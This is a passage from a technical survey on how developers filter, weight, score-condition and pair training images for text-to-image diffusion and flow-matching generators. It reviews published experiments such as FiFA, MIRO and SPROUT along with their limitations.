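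Ding and colleagues trained a network to rate images by their effect on a small generator's training. Keeping the 6 million highest-rated images gave a much worse FID (48.20) than using 6 million random ones (about 20.7). The top images were mostly clean and simple, often with plain backgrounds, so they were easy to learn but taught the generator little. Discarding the top of the ranking and sampling mainly from the middle and lower-middle gave an FID of 18.22. Because the rating is not a preference score, this result doesn't imply that developers should discard the images people like best, but they should look at the top of a ranking before training on it alone.

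### Filters in recent technical reports

Developers still use fixed cut-offs to filter LAION's images. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) describes keeping images with an aesthetic score above 5 and a resolution above 512 pixels, then writing new captions for them. In *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the developers divided 39 million images into ten groups by aesthetic score and looked at examples from each before choosing to discard the lower five groups.

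A developer can instead keep a fixed share of the images, such as the top half by score. This gives a predictable amount of data, but the score an image needs depends on the rest of the pool. The rule can keep many poor images from a poor pool, and it discards good ones from an excellent pool.

Fine-T2I's photographs show how much pools differ. Ma and colleagues kept only photographs that scored at least 6.5, and also dropped extremely large files. This left 74% of the photographs from Unsplash, 50% from Pexels and 20% from Pixabay. Keeping the top half of each source instead would have discarded many good Unsplash images and admitted many weaker ones from Pixabay.

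*SeFi-Image* (2026) sets separate minimum scores for aesthetics, technical quality, composition, clarity of the subject, how well a caption could describe the image, and value for training. It also uses scores for visual faults and politically sensitive content to exclude images. An error in any one of these scores can remove a good image. The fine-tuning set has about 650,000 images, including 200,000 with a lot of Chinese text.

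A single aesthetic score can also remove unusual styles. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) uses such a score to reduce the number of unattractive images while trying to preserve a range of realistic, artistic and design images. It uses separate checks for technical faults. One saves each image as a JPEG and discards it if the file is unusually small for its number of pixels, a sign of heavy compression or missing detail.

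*WeLM-Image* (2026) trains an internal aesthetic model on comparisons between images, using the same principle as chess-style ratings. It applies the model to a pool of 600 million images that have already passed quality and safety checks. Most images receive middling scores. It stores the scores so that training sets with different balances of quality and variety can be built later. Storing them takes almost no resources and avoids rescoring the pool when a cut-off turns out to be wrong.

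### How strict to be

A stricter rule raises the average score but leaves fewer images or requires more computation. Under the normal distribution assumed earlier, the best of 64 images scores on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight and 1.03 for the best of four. Generating 64 images instead of eight therefore takes eight times as many images but less than doubles the gain in score. With the earlier correlation of 0.48 between score and actual quality within a prompt, the average quality of the chosen image rises only from 0.68 to 1.12 standard deviations above the mean.

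Published fine-tuning sets range from thousands of images to millions. *Alchemist* (Startsev and Ustyuzhanin, 2025) used a pre-trained generator to estimate which images would help most and kept 3,350. Fine-tuning on them improved five public generators while preserving their variety and style. Fine-T2I is nearly 2,000 times as large and also improved the generators that Ma and colleagues tested. Meta also saw improvement with 2,000 hand-picked images. These experiments used different generators and image sources, so they don't show which size is best. A developer can compare sizes by fine-tuning on sets selected at two or three levels of strictness, and on a random set from the same source, for the same number of steps.

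Stricter filtering does not help if the score conflicts with the purpose of training. Ma and colleagues give an example in which images with higher aesthetic scores look less natural than lower-scoring ones. They note that people used to favour highly stylised images but now tend to prefer realistic ones, so filtering with an old predictor can select for outdated tastes. Even a current aesthetic score may be the wrong choice for a generator that has to make diagrams or pages of text.

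The filter that harmed text rendering in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* shows how this can happen, although it did not use preference scores. It kept 43% of 1.18 billion images, using limits on brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity, watermarks and other properties. The limits on brightness and complexity probably removed many pages of black text on a white background, which would explain why the generator's text suffered most. Each limit looks reasonable on its own. The overall score on DPG-Bench, a common benchmark, hardly changed, and only a separate test of text rendering showed the full damage.

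After this result, the MOSS developers kept images with watermarks, blurred faces or compression marks and described these faults in the captions. The generator can then learn from the rest of the image and associate the fault with the words for it, without learning to produce the fault for every prompt. Wu and colleagues did much the same with the label "Weird image."

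## Weighting images by score instead of discarding them

A cut-off of 0.8 keeps an image that scores 0.81 and discards one that scores 0.79, although preference models often make errors larger than that difference. Weighting avoids this abrupt change by keeping every image and making its loss count more the higher it scores. The drawback is that bad images still influence training, by an amount that depends on the weighting formula.

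### What weighted training fits

Suppose the candidate images for a prompt come from a distribution $q(x)$, such as the generator's own output. Ordinary training on these images fits $q$. If each image has a weight $w(x) \geq 0$, the expected loss is

$$\int q(x)\, w(x)\, \ell_\theta(x)\, dx = Z \int p(x)\, \ell_\theta(x)\, dx, \qquad p(x) = \frac{q(x)\, w(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z = \int q(x)\, w(x)\, dx$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the generator's parameters $\theta$, minimising the weighted loss on images from $q$ is the same as minimising the ordinary loss on images from $p$. Weighted training therefore fits a distribution proportional to $q$ times $w$. If one image has twice the weight of another, the generator learns to make it twice as often relative to the other as before.

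With filtering, where every weight is 0 or 1, the generator fits $q$ restricted to the images that pass.

*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for flow matching, the training method behind Stable Diffusion 3 and many other recent generators. In flow matching, the network predicts the direction from noise to the image instead of the noise. The loss is still a squared error, so the weights are applied in the same way. The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution perfectly, which no real network does. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) also notes that a diffusion model's loss is only a bound on the likelihood of the images, so theory based on exact likelihoods describes weighted training only roughly.

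### Linear and exponential weights

A developer wants a higher average score but also wants the generator to stay close to $q$, because it may lose variety or learn the preference model's mistakes if it moves too far. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) expresses this trade-off as finding the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[s(x)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

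where the KL divergence measures how far $p$ is from $q$, and $\alpha > 0$ sets the penalty for distance. The solution is $p^*(x) = q(x)\, e^{s(x)/\alpha} / Z$. One can check this by rewriting the objective as $\alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when $p = p^*$. Training with the weights $w = e^{s/\alpha}$ fits exactly this distribution, so exponential weights give the best trade-off by this measure. The constant $\alpha$ is the temperature, and a lower temperature concentrates the weight on the highest scores.

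The table shows how several rules divide the total weight among four images of the sleeping cat with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Rule | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.55 |
| Linear, $w = s$ | 41% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 0.68 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.5 | 44% | 29% | 16% | 11% | 0.69 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.1 | 87% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.87 |
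| Cut at 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

Linear weights give the two worst images 27% of the total weight, so their faults still influence training considerably. Exponential weights at a temperature of 0.1 give them under 1%, and the cut removes them entirely. The temperature matters as much as the formula, since exponential weights at 0.5 also give the two worst images 27%.

Linear weights also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 5 to all four scores would raise the share of the two worst images from 27% to 48%, but would not change the shares under exponential weights. This matters for preference models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no fixed zero. Their scores can also be negative, as many ImageReward scores are, and a negative linear weight would train the generator to increase its error on that image. With a Bradley-Terry model and exponential weights at a temperature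 of 1, the ratio of two images' weights equals the predicted odds that people prefer the first to the second. An image that scores 0.8 higher than another therefore counts 2.2 times as much.

Exponential weights can still favour easy prompts. If a typical image of a calm sea scores 0.75 and a typical image of a handshake scores 0.55, each sea image counts about seven times as much as each handshake image at a temperature of 0.1. Because real networks can't fit every prompt perfectly, they fit the heavily weighted ones better. Dividing each image's weight by the sum of the weights for its prompt prevents this.

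For the same average score, exponential weights stay closer to the original distribution than filtering does, as measured by KL divergence. Under the normal distribution assumed earlier, picking the best of eight images raises the average score by 1.42 standard deviations, with a divergence of 1.20. Exponential weights reach the same average with a divergence of 1.01, while keeping only the top 19% of images has a divergence of 1.65. If closeness instead means that no image may become more than ten times as likely as before, keeping the top tenth and discarding the rest gives the highest average score.

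Low temperatures also concentrate the weight on a few images, so the generator can overfit to them even though the set looks large. A standard measure of the equivalent number of equally weighted images is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. For the four cats, this is 3.2 with linear weights but only 1.3 with exponential weights at 0.1. Training also uses as much computation on the worst cat as on the best. A developer can avoid this by drawing images for each training batch with probability proportional to their weight, which gives the same loss on average.

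### An experiment with linear weights

Lee and colleagues used the score itself as the weight, which *Diffusion Controller* (2026) calls heuristic. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights cannot be negative. The weighting is mild. For example, if a third of the images for a prompt are good, and the model scores good images 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, the good images' share of the weight rises from one third to two thirds.

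The researchers made their prompts by combining 25 objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six, and eight backgrounds. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 27,528 images for these prompts, and labellers marked 46.5% as good, 48.5% as bad and skipped the rest. More than half of the images came from prompts that combined several requirements, such as two blue dogs in the forest, and labellers marked only 36% of these as good.

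The generator then trained on three kinds of images: the labelled ones, about 16,000 more that only the preference model had scored, and 625,000 regularisation images from LAION with high aesthetic scores. In the notation used earlier, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[s(x, c)\, \ell_\theta(x, c)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{LAION}}\big[\ell_\theta(x, c)\big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the regularisation images. Each of the 10,000 updates used 256 generated images and 256 from LAION. The generator therefore trained on each generated image about 60 times on average, but on each LAION image only about four times.

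Lee and colleagues tested the fine-tuned generator with human raters on 120 prompts. Half had objects from the labelled data, and half had new ones (bears, wolves, tigers, rabbits and roses). In each comparison, nine raters judged four images from the fine-tuned generator against four from the original, without knowing which were which, and could declare a tie. On 50% of the prompts, at least seven of the nine thought the fine-tuned generator's images matched the prompt better. The improvement was largest for numbers. With objects from the labelled data, the fine-tuned generator won 69% of the votes for number prompts and lost 12%, compared with 59% and 10% for colours and 53% and 14% for backgrounds.

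Image quality fell slightly on one measure. The original generator won at least seven of nine votes for quality on 15% of the prompts, and the fine-tuned one did so on 10%. But on familiar objects, the fine-tuned generator won more individual votes for quality than it lost in all three categories. Lee and colleagues also noticed oversaturated colours, duplicated objects and less variety among images for the same prompt. They suspect that labellers marked many oversaturated images as good, since the labels were mainly about how well an image matched its prompt.

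Leaving out parts of the training data shows how much each part contributes. The table gives the average predicted score on the 120 test prompts and the FID, which is measured here against photographs from MS-COCO, a public set of captioned images.

| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Trained on labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
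| Labelled, unlabelled and regularisation images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone raised the average score but nearly doubled the FID. Adding the unlabelled images improved both measures, because the preference model could score them with almost no effort. Adding the regularisation images brought the FID most of the way back to its original value without lowering the average score. The scores come from the same preference model that set the training weights, so they are weaker evidence than the human votes that the match improved.

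Picking the best four of 16 images, without training the generator, did almost as well as fine-tuning. On 46% of the prompts, at least seven of nine raters thought the selected images matched the prompt better than four random ones, compared with 50% for fine-tuning. When the two methods were compared directly, at least seven raters preferred the fine-tuned generator's images for alignment on 20% of the prompts and the selected images on 10%. For quality, they preferred the selected images on 20% and the fine-tuned generator's on 3%.

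Fine-tuning was most useful when prompts specified a number of new objects, where it won 53% of the votes for alignment and lost 27%. For numbers of familiar objects, it did slightly worse than selection, winning 33% and losing 35%. Overall, fine-tuning followed prompts as well as or slightly better than a method that makes four times as many images, but produced lower-quality images.

The experiment doesn't show that weighting is better than filtering. Lee and colleagues did not train a version with equal weights, or a version that used only the images labelled good, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the weights.

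### Exponential weights compared with filtering

Black and colleagues compared exponential weights with a cut-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4, over repeated rounds of generating and training. They used prompts naming animals and three scores: small file size, large file size, and LAION's predicted aesthetic rating. The two rules did about equally well on all three, so they preferred the cut-off, which is simpler and doesn't require training on the rejected images. Only the aesthetic rating predicts human taste, but the result is consistent with the small theoretical difference between the two rules.

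Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with exponential weights and compared the result with RAFT, a method that repeatedly trains on the highest-scoring images. They scored images with CLIP and used prompts that specified positions, such as a banana to the left of an apple. In their examples, the weighted version more often put the objects in the right place and made them look natural. But the main evidence is a set of example images, and CLIP scores are not predictions of human preference.

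Their examples also show that weighting alone doesn't preserve variety. The exponentially weighted version and RAFT both produced nearly identical images for a prompt. When Fan and colleagues penalised differences between the new network's predictions and the original's, variety returned with both methods, so the penalty seems to matter more for variety than the choice between weighting and filtering. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same loss of variety, especially when a generator repeatedly trains on its own output.

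*Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with PickScore as the reward. Without a KL penalty, different random seeds gave nearly identical images, and the penalty prevented this. So far, comparisons between exponential weights and filtering give developers little reason to expect weighting to outperform a well-chosen filter.

Another limitation, which filtering shares, is that an image has the same weight at every noise level. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) points out that this makes it unclear which generation steps deserve credit. If an image shows a cat in a good pose but with a deformed paw, a low weight reduces what the generator learns from both the early steps, which set the layout, and the later ones, which add detail.

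Exponential weighting remains in use. *AesRM* (2026) applies it to the video generator Wan2.2, using a preference model that compares a reference video with a generated one. Combining comparisons in both directions made the weights more stable. Some newer reinforcement learning methods also use weighting. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), the loss of one such method, DiffusionNFT, combines a weighted regression term with a term that keeps the generator near its previous version.

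### Giving the generator the score as an input

A third option is to train on every image at full weight but give the generator each image's score along with the prompt, so that it learns what images with high and low scores look like. When making a new image, the developer asks for a high score. The "Weird image" label described earlier is a simple version with only two levels.

Suppose the developer divides the scores into eight bins with equal numbers of images. Requesting the top bin is meant to produce the same distribution as training on only the best eighth, but the network also learns from the other seven eighths, which can still show what a shoe looks like or how light falls on a floor. The developer can also change the requested score after training, which filtering doesn't allow.

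In *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (2024), Dufour, Besnier and colleagues compared this option with weighting and filtering. They trained small generators from scratch on captioned web images. They used a version of CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image, then divided the scores into eight equal bins. Filtering discarded the lowest three bins, while weighting used weights that rose linearly from 0 for the lowest bin to 1 for the highest. Coverage, in the last column, measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones reproduce.

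| Training method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, equal weights | 91.9 | 25.96 | 0.222 |
| Linear weights | 98.3 | 25.15 | 0.155 |
| Filtering | 85.8 | 26.52 | 0.233 |
| Score as an input | 69.4 | 26.16 | 0.315 |

Giving the network the score produced the best FID and coverage, while filtering produced a slightly higher CLIP score. In a test with 36 people and ten pairs of images per competing method, participants preferred the score-conditioned generator's images for quality in 95% of cases and for matching the prompt in 89%.

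Weighting did worse than using all images equally. The weights alone don't easily explain this. The three bins that filtering discarded had only 11% of the total weight, so the weighted data should have been fairly similar to the filtered data. The result is a reason to be cautious about linear weights, but Dufour and colleagues did not test exponential ones. Their score also measured only how well the caption fit the image, so a low-scoring image could still be good. A low preference score may mean that the image itself is bad, in which case keeping it may help less.

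Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025), in *MIRO*, extended the method to seven scores. Four predict human preference or aesthetic ratings (ImageReward, HPS v2, PickScore and LAION's aesthetic predictor), and the others measure alignment with the prompt, visual reasoning and scientific correctness. The training works as follows:

1. Every preference model scores all 16 million training images.
2. Each score becomes a bin number, with equal numbers of images in each bin. This puts the seven different scales on a common footing.
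3. The network converts the seven bin numbers into tokens and processes them together with the tokens of the prompt.
4. To make an image, the network predicts each step once with the highest bins and once with the lowest, and exaggerates the difference between the two.

The last step uses the same arithmetic as guidance with a negative prompt. MIRO scored 57 on GenEval, against 52 for the same 0.36-billion-parameter generator trained without scores, and averaged 1.06 on ImageReward, against 0.52. It reached the other generator's final aesthetic score in one nineteenth of the training steps, and that generator's final ImageReward score in less than a third of them. When a vision-language model wrote half of the captions, MIRO scored 68 on GenEval, against 57 for the generator trained without scores and 67 for FLUX-dev, which has 12 billion parameters.

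The choice of scores had a large effect. A generator trained with only the aesthetic score had the highest aesthetic rating, 6.65, but scored just 33 on GenEval. Dropping the aesthetic score from the seven raised GenEval from 57 to 63 and lowered the aesthetic rating from 6.28 to 5.05. Filtering a training set determines the balance between aesthetics and GenEval before training starts, but with the version trained on mixed captions, the developers could adjust it without retraining. Asking for an aesthetic level of 0.625 instead of the maximum of 1 raised GenEval from 68 to 75 and lowered the aesthetic rating from 6.28 to 5.24.

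Dufour and colleagues did not compare MIRO with training on a filtered set, so we can't tell from their results which is better. Part of their training data was already filtered, because it came from LAION images with an aesthetic score of at least 6. Most of the reported gains are also in the scores that the network received during training, although GenEval is a separate test. Asking for the top bin on all seven scores can also be a problem, because few training images may score that high on all of them. If each score had eight equally full bins and the scores were independent, only about one image in two million would qualify. Real scores tend to rise together, which makes such images more common, but the network may still have to extrapolate from few examples.

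The benefit was smaller on other data. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) tested MIRO on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. GenEval rose by five points, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.12 to 0.29. CutMix, which combines parts of different training images, gave a larger improvement without any preference scores.

Scoring the 16 million images for MIRO took 369 hours on H100 processors, or 131 hours without the slowest of the seven scoring models. A developer who already has a generator can add the scores without retraining it from scratch. Dufour and colleagues trained a generator without scores for 450,000 steps and with them for the last 50,000, and it reached an aesthetic score of 6.22, an ImageReward score of 0.88 and a GenEval score of 56. Training with the scores for all 500,000 steps gave 6.28, 1.06 and 57.

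## Selecting preference pairs and prompts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on preference pairs and uses the images that people dislike as examples of what to avoid, whereas filtering discards those images and weighting gives them little influence. A developer using DPO therefore has to select pairs instead of single images, and the margin between the two images' scores matters more than either score.

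### Learning from both images in a pair

DPO began as a method for language models, and its original form requires the probability that the model gives to an output. Computing this probability for an image from a diffusion model is impractical, so Wallace and colleagues replaced it in 2023 with the generator's error in predicting noise. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared error for a noisy version of image $x$, given its prompt, and let $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the error of a frozen copy of the original generator on the same noisy image. The difference $d(x) = e_\theta(x) - e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is negative if training has made the generator better at reconstructing the image. For a better image $x_w$ and a worse image $x_l$, the loss is

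$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,d(x_w) - d(x_l)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $-\beta\, d(x)$ as the score. Minimising it pushes the generator towards images like the better one and away from images like the worse one. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the generator closer to the original.

When training starts, both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 5,000, and training lowers the error on the cat with the shoe by 0.0001 and raises the error on the cat without it by the same amount. The loss falls to 0.31. The factor that scales the gradient, $\sigma(\beta[d(x_w)-d(x_l)])$, falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so this pair now has less influence. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum-DPO++* that the factor approaches 1 when the generator favours the worse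 image and 0 when it clearly favours the better one. Wrong labels can therefore have the most influence, as they can when training a preference model.

Pairs of nearly equal images slow training because another person could easily have chosen the other image. Labels that disagree push the generator in opposite directions and partly cancel. If 95% of people would pick the same image in each pair, a large set of such pairs initially pushes the generator in the right direction 90% as strongly as it would if everyone agreed. If only 55% would, the push is 10% as strong, and the generator needs about nine times as many pairs to move equally far, which takes about nine times as much computation.

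### FiFA: 5,000 pairs out of 850,000

Pick-a-Pic v2, a larger release of the Pick-a-Pic choices, contains many such pairs. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that most of its pairs have small margins according to PickScore. In a low-margin example, the two images differ mainly in style. In a high-margin example, for a prompt about a cat knight, only one image contains a cat. Their method, FiFA, selects pairs as follows:

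1. **Measure the margin.** A preference model scores both images, and FiFA takes the absolute difference. Yang and colleagues use PickScore for Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPS v2 for the HPD v2 data.
2. **Rate the prompt.** GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, rates each prompt up to 10. It favours clear prompts of moderate difficulty that could teach the generator several concepts, and gives 0 to sexual or violent ones. "BATMAN" gets 3, while a detailed prompt about a teddy bear and a sunken steam train gets 8.
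3. **Measure how unusual the prompt is.** FiFA converts every prompt to a vector and finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A prompt with many near-copies has a small distance.
4. **Combine the three.** Each pair gets the importance score

$$f = |s_w - s_l| + \alpha\, q + \gamma \log \lVert v - v_k \rVert,$$

   where $q$ is the prompt's rating, $v$ its vector and $v_k$ the vector of the neighbour. Yang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.
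5. **Take the top of the list.** FiFA keeps the 5,000 pairs with the highest $f$, with at most five per prompt. If this limit leaves too few pairs, it doubles the limit.

Margins are easier to compare across prompts than scores are, because a shift in all the scores for one prompt cancels out. But since the margin is an absolute value, a pair still gets a high margin and keeps its human label when PickScore gives a much higher score to the image that the person rejected. Such a label may be a mistake, so a developer might want to inspect these pairs separately.

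The scales of the three terms also matter. Yang and colleagues report PickScores multiplied by 100, with averages around 21. Without the factor of 100, the margins would be tiny beside a prompt rating of up to 10, and $f$ would select almost entirely by prompt.

Selecting by margin alone lowers the average prompt rating from 6.81 in the full dataset to 5.71 and reduces the variety of words in the prompts. Adding the rating with $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the average to 7.84. The selected pairs cover about 2,000 of the 59,000 prompts.

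The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger version. Both scores are averages on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, multiplied by 100. The hours for FiFA include the time spent scoring the pairs and prompts.

| Generator | Training pairs | GPU-hours | PickScore | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | – | 20.82 | 26.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All 850,000 | 56 | 21.19 | 26.37 |
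| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5,000 from FiFA | 14 | 21.64 | 26.95 |
| SDXL | None | – | 22.23 | 26.85 |
| SDXL | All 850,000 | 1,760 | 22.73 | 27.32 |
| SDXL | 5,000 from FiFA | 18 | 22.76 | 27.42 |

The two SDXL versions have almost the same scores, but people preferred the FiFA version. Three annotators compared the two versions' images for each of 400 prompts. Overall, they preferred the FiFA version's image 54.8% of the time and the full-data version's image 37.0% of the time. The FiFA version also led by 17 percentage points for looks and 15 for matching the prompt. The margin of error on the overall lead of 18 points would be about nine points even if the three annotators had always agreed, which would leave only 400 independent judgements.

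### How much of the gain comes from selection

The two SDXL versions differ in more than their data. The full-data version is a published model that other researchers trained for 1,000 steps, whereas Yang and colleagues trained theirs for 100 steps of 128 pairs. They estimated the 1,760 hours by extrapolating from the time taken by the first 20 steps. Most of the time saved therefore comes from a much shorter run, which a developer could also try with unselected pairs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they trained both versions themselves, but the full-data run used batches 16 times as large and a tenth of the learning rate.

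Smaller experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 give better evidence for the selection itself. Training on FiFA's set gave higher PickScores than training on small random sets of pairs or on pairs chosen because their better image scored highly. Low-margin pairs did worst. Selecting only by prompt rating or only by variety didn't particularly help, and removing the 10% of pairs with the largest margins before running FiFA hurt the result considerably. The margin therefore seems to explain most of the gain.

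PickScore rose as Yang and colleagues enlarged the selected set to 5,000 pairs, then fell when they added more. They suggest that smaller sets led to overfitting, while larger ones included less informative pairs and worse prompts. The best size probably depends on the dataset, and they expect it to be larger for cleaner data.

In most of these experiments, the model that selected the pairs also scored the results. FiFA also beat random selection when ImageReward did both, so the advantage isn't specific to PickScore. However, a generator can improve on one score and not on another. When Yang and colleagues trained SDXL on HPD v2 pairs selected by HPS v2, its average HPS v2 score rose from 26.85 to 27.26, but its PickScore fell slightly, from 22.28 to 22.24.

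They also tried weighting the pairs by margin. For each pair, part of the loss treats the worse image as the better one, and this part grows as the margin shrinks, so a pair with equal scores has almost no net effect at the start of training. Even with this weighting, FiFA's pairs gave better results than the alternatives.

Training on all the pairs also made the generator produce more harmful images. Yang and colleagues generated 200 images for each of three prompts, "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl", and three of the researchers labelled nudity and other harmful content. For every prompt, full-data training increased the rate of harmful images by at least 30% compared with the original generator, while the FiFA version had a lower rate than the original. This is probably because users of the Pick-a-Pic app wrote many sexual prompts, which the language model rated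 0. Preference labels record only which image someone liked better for a prompt, so they can't be used to judge whether a generator should learn from that prompt.

### Pairs labelled by preference models

FiFA selects from pairs that people have already labelled. A preference model can also supply the labels, which makes it cheap to build new pairs from current generators. In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Karthik, Coskun and colleagues took the prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and made one image per prompt with each of four generators. They compared the images using five scoring models, including PickScore, ImageReward and a version of HPS v2, and ranked each image by its share of wins. They estimate that such a dataset costs about $200, compared with about $50,000 for Pick-a-Pic v2. The lower figure excludes the cost of the human ratings used to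 train the scoring models.

One method trains on ranked images with a version of DPO that penalises swapping the best and worst images more than swapping the middle two. Training on 240,000 images this way improved Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which had already been trained with DPO on 3 million human preferences. The images came from different generators, so part of the improvement may come from imitating the strongest of them.

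*Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Ovis Team, describes a similar step in building a 7-billion-parameter generator that specialises in rendering text. The team first assembled a pool of good images. About 90% were generated images that had passed several automatic scorers, including HPSv3, CLIP and PickScore, and the rest were posters, illustrations and other design work. The generator then made a second image for each prompt, several models scored both images, and the one with the higher combined score became the preferred image in the pair. During training, the team mixed these pairs with human preference data.

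The Ovis Team also addressed a weakness of the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two errors. In the earlier example, the loss fell to 0.31 because the error on the better image fell by 0.0001 and the error on the worse image rose by 0.0001. It would fall to the same value if the error on the better image rose by 0.0001 and the error on the worse image rose by 0.0003, even though the generator would then reconstruct both images less accurately. To prevent this, the team weakened the push away from the worse image whenever it conflicted with learning the better one. Without this safeguard, the generator often produced noisy images with visible faults.

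Machine labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, with human choices from Pick-a-Pic v2. The model tended to favour coherent content and a consistent style, while people gave more weight to photographic realism. Adding more machine labels would repeat this error.

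Their correction needs human labels for a random sample of the pairs. Let $z$ be the human label, 1 if the person preferred the second image and 0 if not, and let $\hat z$ be the machine label. If people label a quarter of the pairs, training uses $\hat z$ as the target for the other three quarters and $\hat z + 4(z - \hat z)$ for the human-labelled ones. When the two labels agree, the target is that label. When the machine label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target is 4, which on average makes up for the same mistake in three pairs without human labels.

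This keeps the average loss correct however bad the machine labels are. With a quarter of the human labels, Pham and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on all of them. But the labelling model must not have been trained on the same human labels, because its labels would then match them too often and the correction would be too small. PickScore, for example, was trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices, so this method could not reliably use those choices to correct its labels.

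### From easy pairs to hard ones

Croitoru and colleagues use pairs with a wider range of score differences than FiFA does, but control when each pair enters training. A preference model ranks the images for each prompt, and their method divides the pairs into five groups by difference in score. Training starts with the largest differences, such as a broken image beside a coherent one. The method adds the next group after every 400 steps, so all five are in use for the last 8,400 of 10,000 steps. It excludes pairs whose scores differ by less than a set minimum, because neither image is clearly better.

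Curriculum-DPO++ also trains more parameters as the pairs get harder, because training many parameters on the easy pairs could cause overfitting. It starts with small corrections to the network's middle layers, then allows larger corrections to more layers.

Croitoru and colleagues tested this on a fast generator derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. On 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, its average HPS v2 score was 0.280 before training, 0.285 after DPO with pairs in random order, 0.301 with pairs ordered by difficulty, and 0.305 when the adjustable part of the network also grew. Its scores for how well the images matched the prompts were 0.509, 0.516, 0.523 and 0.524, respectively. In each case, they evaluated the results with the same score they had used to rank the training pairs, and they did not test with human raters, so the advantage of the ordering is less certain than that of FiFA's selection.

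They also made pairs without a preference model. The generator makes the better image from the full prompt and the worse one from the same prompt with part of its vector representation erased. Training starts with 90% erased, which makes the difference between the images obvious, and ends with 10%. For Stable Diffusion on simple prompts about animals, this raised the prompt-matching score from 0.680 to 0.747, compared with 0.774 when a scoring model ranked the images. It hardly changed the score for the faster generator.

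### Choosing prompts before making any images

When a developer generates the training images, some prompts waste computation. If the generator makes eight equally good images of a calm sea, or eight equally bad images of a handshake, it can learn nothing from comparisons between them. The developer can identify these prompts from the margins between preference scores only after generating the images.

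Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, predict from the text alone which prompts will be useful. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reinforcement learning method that compares 24 images per prompt. Generating and scoring the images took 56% of the time. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The method chooses eight prompts from a pool of 50,000, at random in the first round.
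2. The generator makes 24 images for each, a scoring program rates them, and the generator trains on the result.
3. The method records the size of the gradient from each prompt's images, relative to the median of the eight. This measures how strongly the prompt changed the generator and requires no extra images.
4. A simple regression on CLIP's text vectors learns to predict these sizes and estimates them for the whole pool.
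5. The estimates become probabilities of acceptance between 0.1 and 1. The method goes through the pool in random order and accepts prompts with these probabilities until it has eight for the next round.

The minimum probability keeps some apparently unhelpful prompts in training. When Hu and colleagues always took the eight highest estimates, training concentrated on far fewer prompts and produced smaller gains. The regression is useful because 100 rounds cover at most 800 of the 50,000 prompts. CGPO, an earlier method, keeps a separate record for each prompt, so it has no information about the rest.

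SPROUT reached random selection's best GenEval score in 2.27 times fewer rounds. Choosing prompts added 5–7% to the time per round, so SPROUT was about 2.1 times faster overall. The final scores were close, at 0.483 for SPROUT, 0.475 for CGPO and 0.470 for random selection, with overlapping margins of error over three runs. The original generator scored 0.426. The benefit of SPROUT was therefore mainly faster training. On counting prompts, its final score was 0.34, below both random selection (0.39) and the original generator (0.37).

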